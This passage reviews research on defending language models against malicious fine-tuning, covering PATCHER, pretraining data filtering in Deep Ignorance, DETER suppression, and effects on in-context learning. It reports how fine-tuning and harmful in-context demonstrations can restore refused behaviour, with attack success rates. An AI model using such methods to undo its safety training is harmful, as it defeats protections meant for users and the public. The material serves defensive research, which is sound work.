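Many early defences assume that an attacker will use LoRA or make only small changes to the weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which prepares a model for malicious fine-tuning of all its weights. It alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, a copy of the model goes through a simulated attack, and PATCHER records the total change in its weights, δ. In the defence stage, the model trains on refusals with the loss

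α*L*<sub>safe</sub>(*w* + δ) + (1 − α)*L*<sub>safe</sub>(*w*),

so that it learns to refuse both with its own weights and after the simulated attack. The main experiments used α = 0.5.

PATCHER can run longer simulated attacks because it reuses each δ for many updates. The main run had 15 rounds, each with 300 attack steps and 1,000 defence steps, or 4,500 attack steps in total. Running a fresh attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would have taken 4.5 million attack steps. The whole process took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

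PATCHER's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B depended on how closely the real attack resembled the simulated ones. When both used data from BeaverTails, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.2%, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. With attack data from PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 37.1% compared with 70.4%. With ToxicDPO, PATCHER barely helped on AdvBench (71.4% compared with 76.1%), though it helped more on the other two safety tests. Some other training settings and objectives also weakened the defence, and the paper suggests simulating a wider range of attacks.

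The size of the benefit also depends on which model judges the answers. With BeaverTails attack data, the main judge, Qwen3-Max, found that the average rate over three safety tests fell from 51% to 21%, a relative reduction of 59%. Four other language models found reductions of only 22% to 27% for the same comparison. PATCHER did better under every judge, but the headline figures probably overstate its advantage.

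PATCHER can also make harmless fine-tuning harder. Accuracy on GSM8K was 29.6% after full fine-tuning but 16.6% to 20.0% with LoRA. Both methods used the same learning rate, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so tuning the rate might narrow the difference. If it doesn't, a customer who chose LoRA to limit forgetting would get a model that is much less accurate on the new task.

On general benchmarks, the defended model did at least as well as the ordinary one. After fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and general instructions, it scored 41.9% on MMLU and 13.7% on IFEval, compared with 35.7% and 13.3% for the ordinary model. When programming instructions replaced the general ones, the MMLU scores were 29.8% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Booster scored about 14% on MMLU with either mixture. Many of its answers were probably in the wrong format, because a model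 that had only lost knowledge should not score so far below guessing.

One test of PATCHER used prompts with demonstrations of harmful requests and compliant answers. The attack success rate was 1.5% with PATCHER and 12.0% after ordinary safety training. PATCHER may have made the model better at refusing or worse at following demonstrations of any kind, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

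### Why a five-shot MMLU score is weak evidence

The three main methods leave much the same gap in the evidence:

| Method | Harmful output | Fine-tuned task | General benchmarks | In-context learning on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody | Yes | Four tasks | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments |
| Panacea | Yes | Four tasks | Not among its two metrics | Not among its two metrics |
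| PATCHER | Yes, including harmful demonstrations | GSM8K | MMLU and IFEval | No separate test |

Adding a five-shot MMLU score would not fill the gap. Each MMLU question stands alone, so knowing the answer to a demonstration question barely helps with the next one, and the letters A to D follow no rule that a model could infer. The demonstrations mostly show how to answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, seven demonstrations raised the original Qwen model's STEM score by only about one point, so completely losing the ability to use them would barely have changed the score.

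A large fall in the score is also ambiguous, because He and Hu's run with the largest in-context gap on arbitrary labels did poorly on MMLU.

A better experiment would run the arbitrary-label test on a model with the defence and one without, each before and after the same fine-tuning job. A defence that acts early could weaken in-context learning before the customer's training begins, and comparing only the fine-tuned models would not show when the damage occurred.

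### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Safety training often suppresses an ability without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning can bring it back. Filtering the pretraining data avoids the problem because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with text on potentially dangerous biology removed.

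The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in the final phase. The weaker filter differed only in the final phase, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, so about 5% were removed. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation.

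The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on the missing subject, over ten times as much as existing defences applied after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, only the organisation that pretrains a model can use this defence, and it has to decide what to leave out before training starts.

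### DETER

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used some of the removed documents to make relearning harder still. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The method has three parts:

1. Rank the pretraining documents by medical content, and remove the highest-ranked ones until they account for 20% of all tokens.
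2. Pretrain on the remaining text in the usual way.
3. After every 50 steps, take one step that raises the loss on the most medical of the removed documents, those that account for the top 5% of tokens.

The suppression steps use their own optimizer history. When they shared one with the other training steps, the model at first seemed much worse at medicine, but a few steps of retraining removed nearly all of the difference. Sharing the history also did far more damage to the model's ability in biology.

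To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi retrained each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model with no filtering. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

| Model parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
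| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The ratio grows quickly with model size, but the token counts are small. For the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of its pretraining data. Every model matched the unfiltered one within the retraining budget. Each model was pretrained only once.

A model can also get better at predicting PubMed text without learning much medicine. When the 521-million-parameter model with filtering alone reached the target, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was still 1.54 higher than the unfiltered model's, slightly worse than before retraining. It had probably learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers but little of their content. This may help explain why filtering looks so much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies also used different subjects and model sizes.

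For the largest model, suppression barely changed the loss on general text, which was 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. But the loss on correct answers to general questions was 0.16 above the unfiltered model's, so the model typically gave each token of a correct answer about 15% less probability (*e*<sup>−0.16</sup> ≈ 0.85). With filtering alone, the reduction was 3%. For biology, the subject closest to medicine, the reductions were about 45% with suppression and 36% with filtering alone.

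Glarou and Jaggi scored every benchmark without demonstrations, so they did not test in-context learning. The small change in loss on general text is weak evidence that in-context learning was preserved, because perplexity did not reveal when it had disappeared in the ICLGuard experiments.

### A model that can use its prompt can use harmful information in it

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and they recommend combining filtering with other defences. None of the defences they tested withstood every attack.

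The same finding suggests that filtering leaves intact at least one kind of in-context learning, the use of facts supplied in the prompt. It doesn't show whether filtered models can learn arbitrary labels as well as unfiltered models can.

A defence that damaged in-context learning could look unusually good on a safety test, because a model that ignores its prompt is less affected by harmful demonstrations and documents. It would also be less affected by harmless material, such as a user's film reviews. Developers should therefore pair each safety test that uses harmful material with a similar test that uses harmless material. If the attack success rate falls while the in-context gap on harmless tasks stays the same, the model has probably become better at refusing. If both fall, the defence may be working partly by making the model worse at using its prompt.

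ICLGuard damaged tasks similar to the one it blocked, so switching off in-context learning only for dangerous subjects would be hard. Tasks similar to dangerous biology include ordinary biology and medicine, which many people have good reasons to use a model for.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking complements filtering. It targets harmful content rather than the ability to learn from a prompt. It trains LoRA adapters to disrupt the model's activations on harmful text while keeping its activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. The harmless text is auxiliary data, so including few-shot prompts in it might help preserve in-context learning, though this needs testing.

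A hosted provider can also screen prompts and answers with a separate system, which leaves the model's weights and its in-context learning unchanged. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on this, because anyone running the model can leave the screening out.
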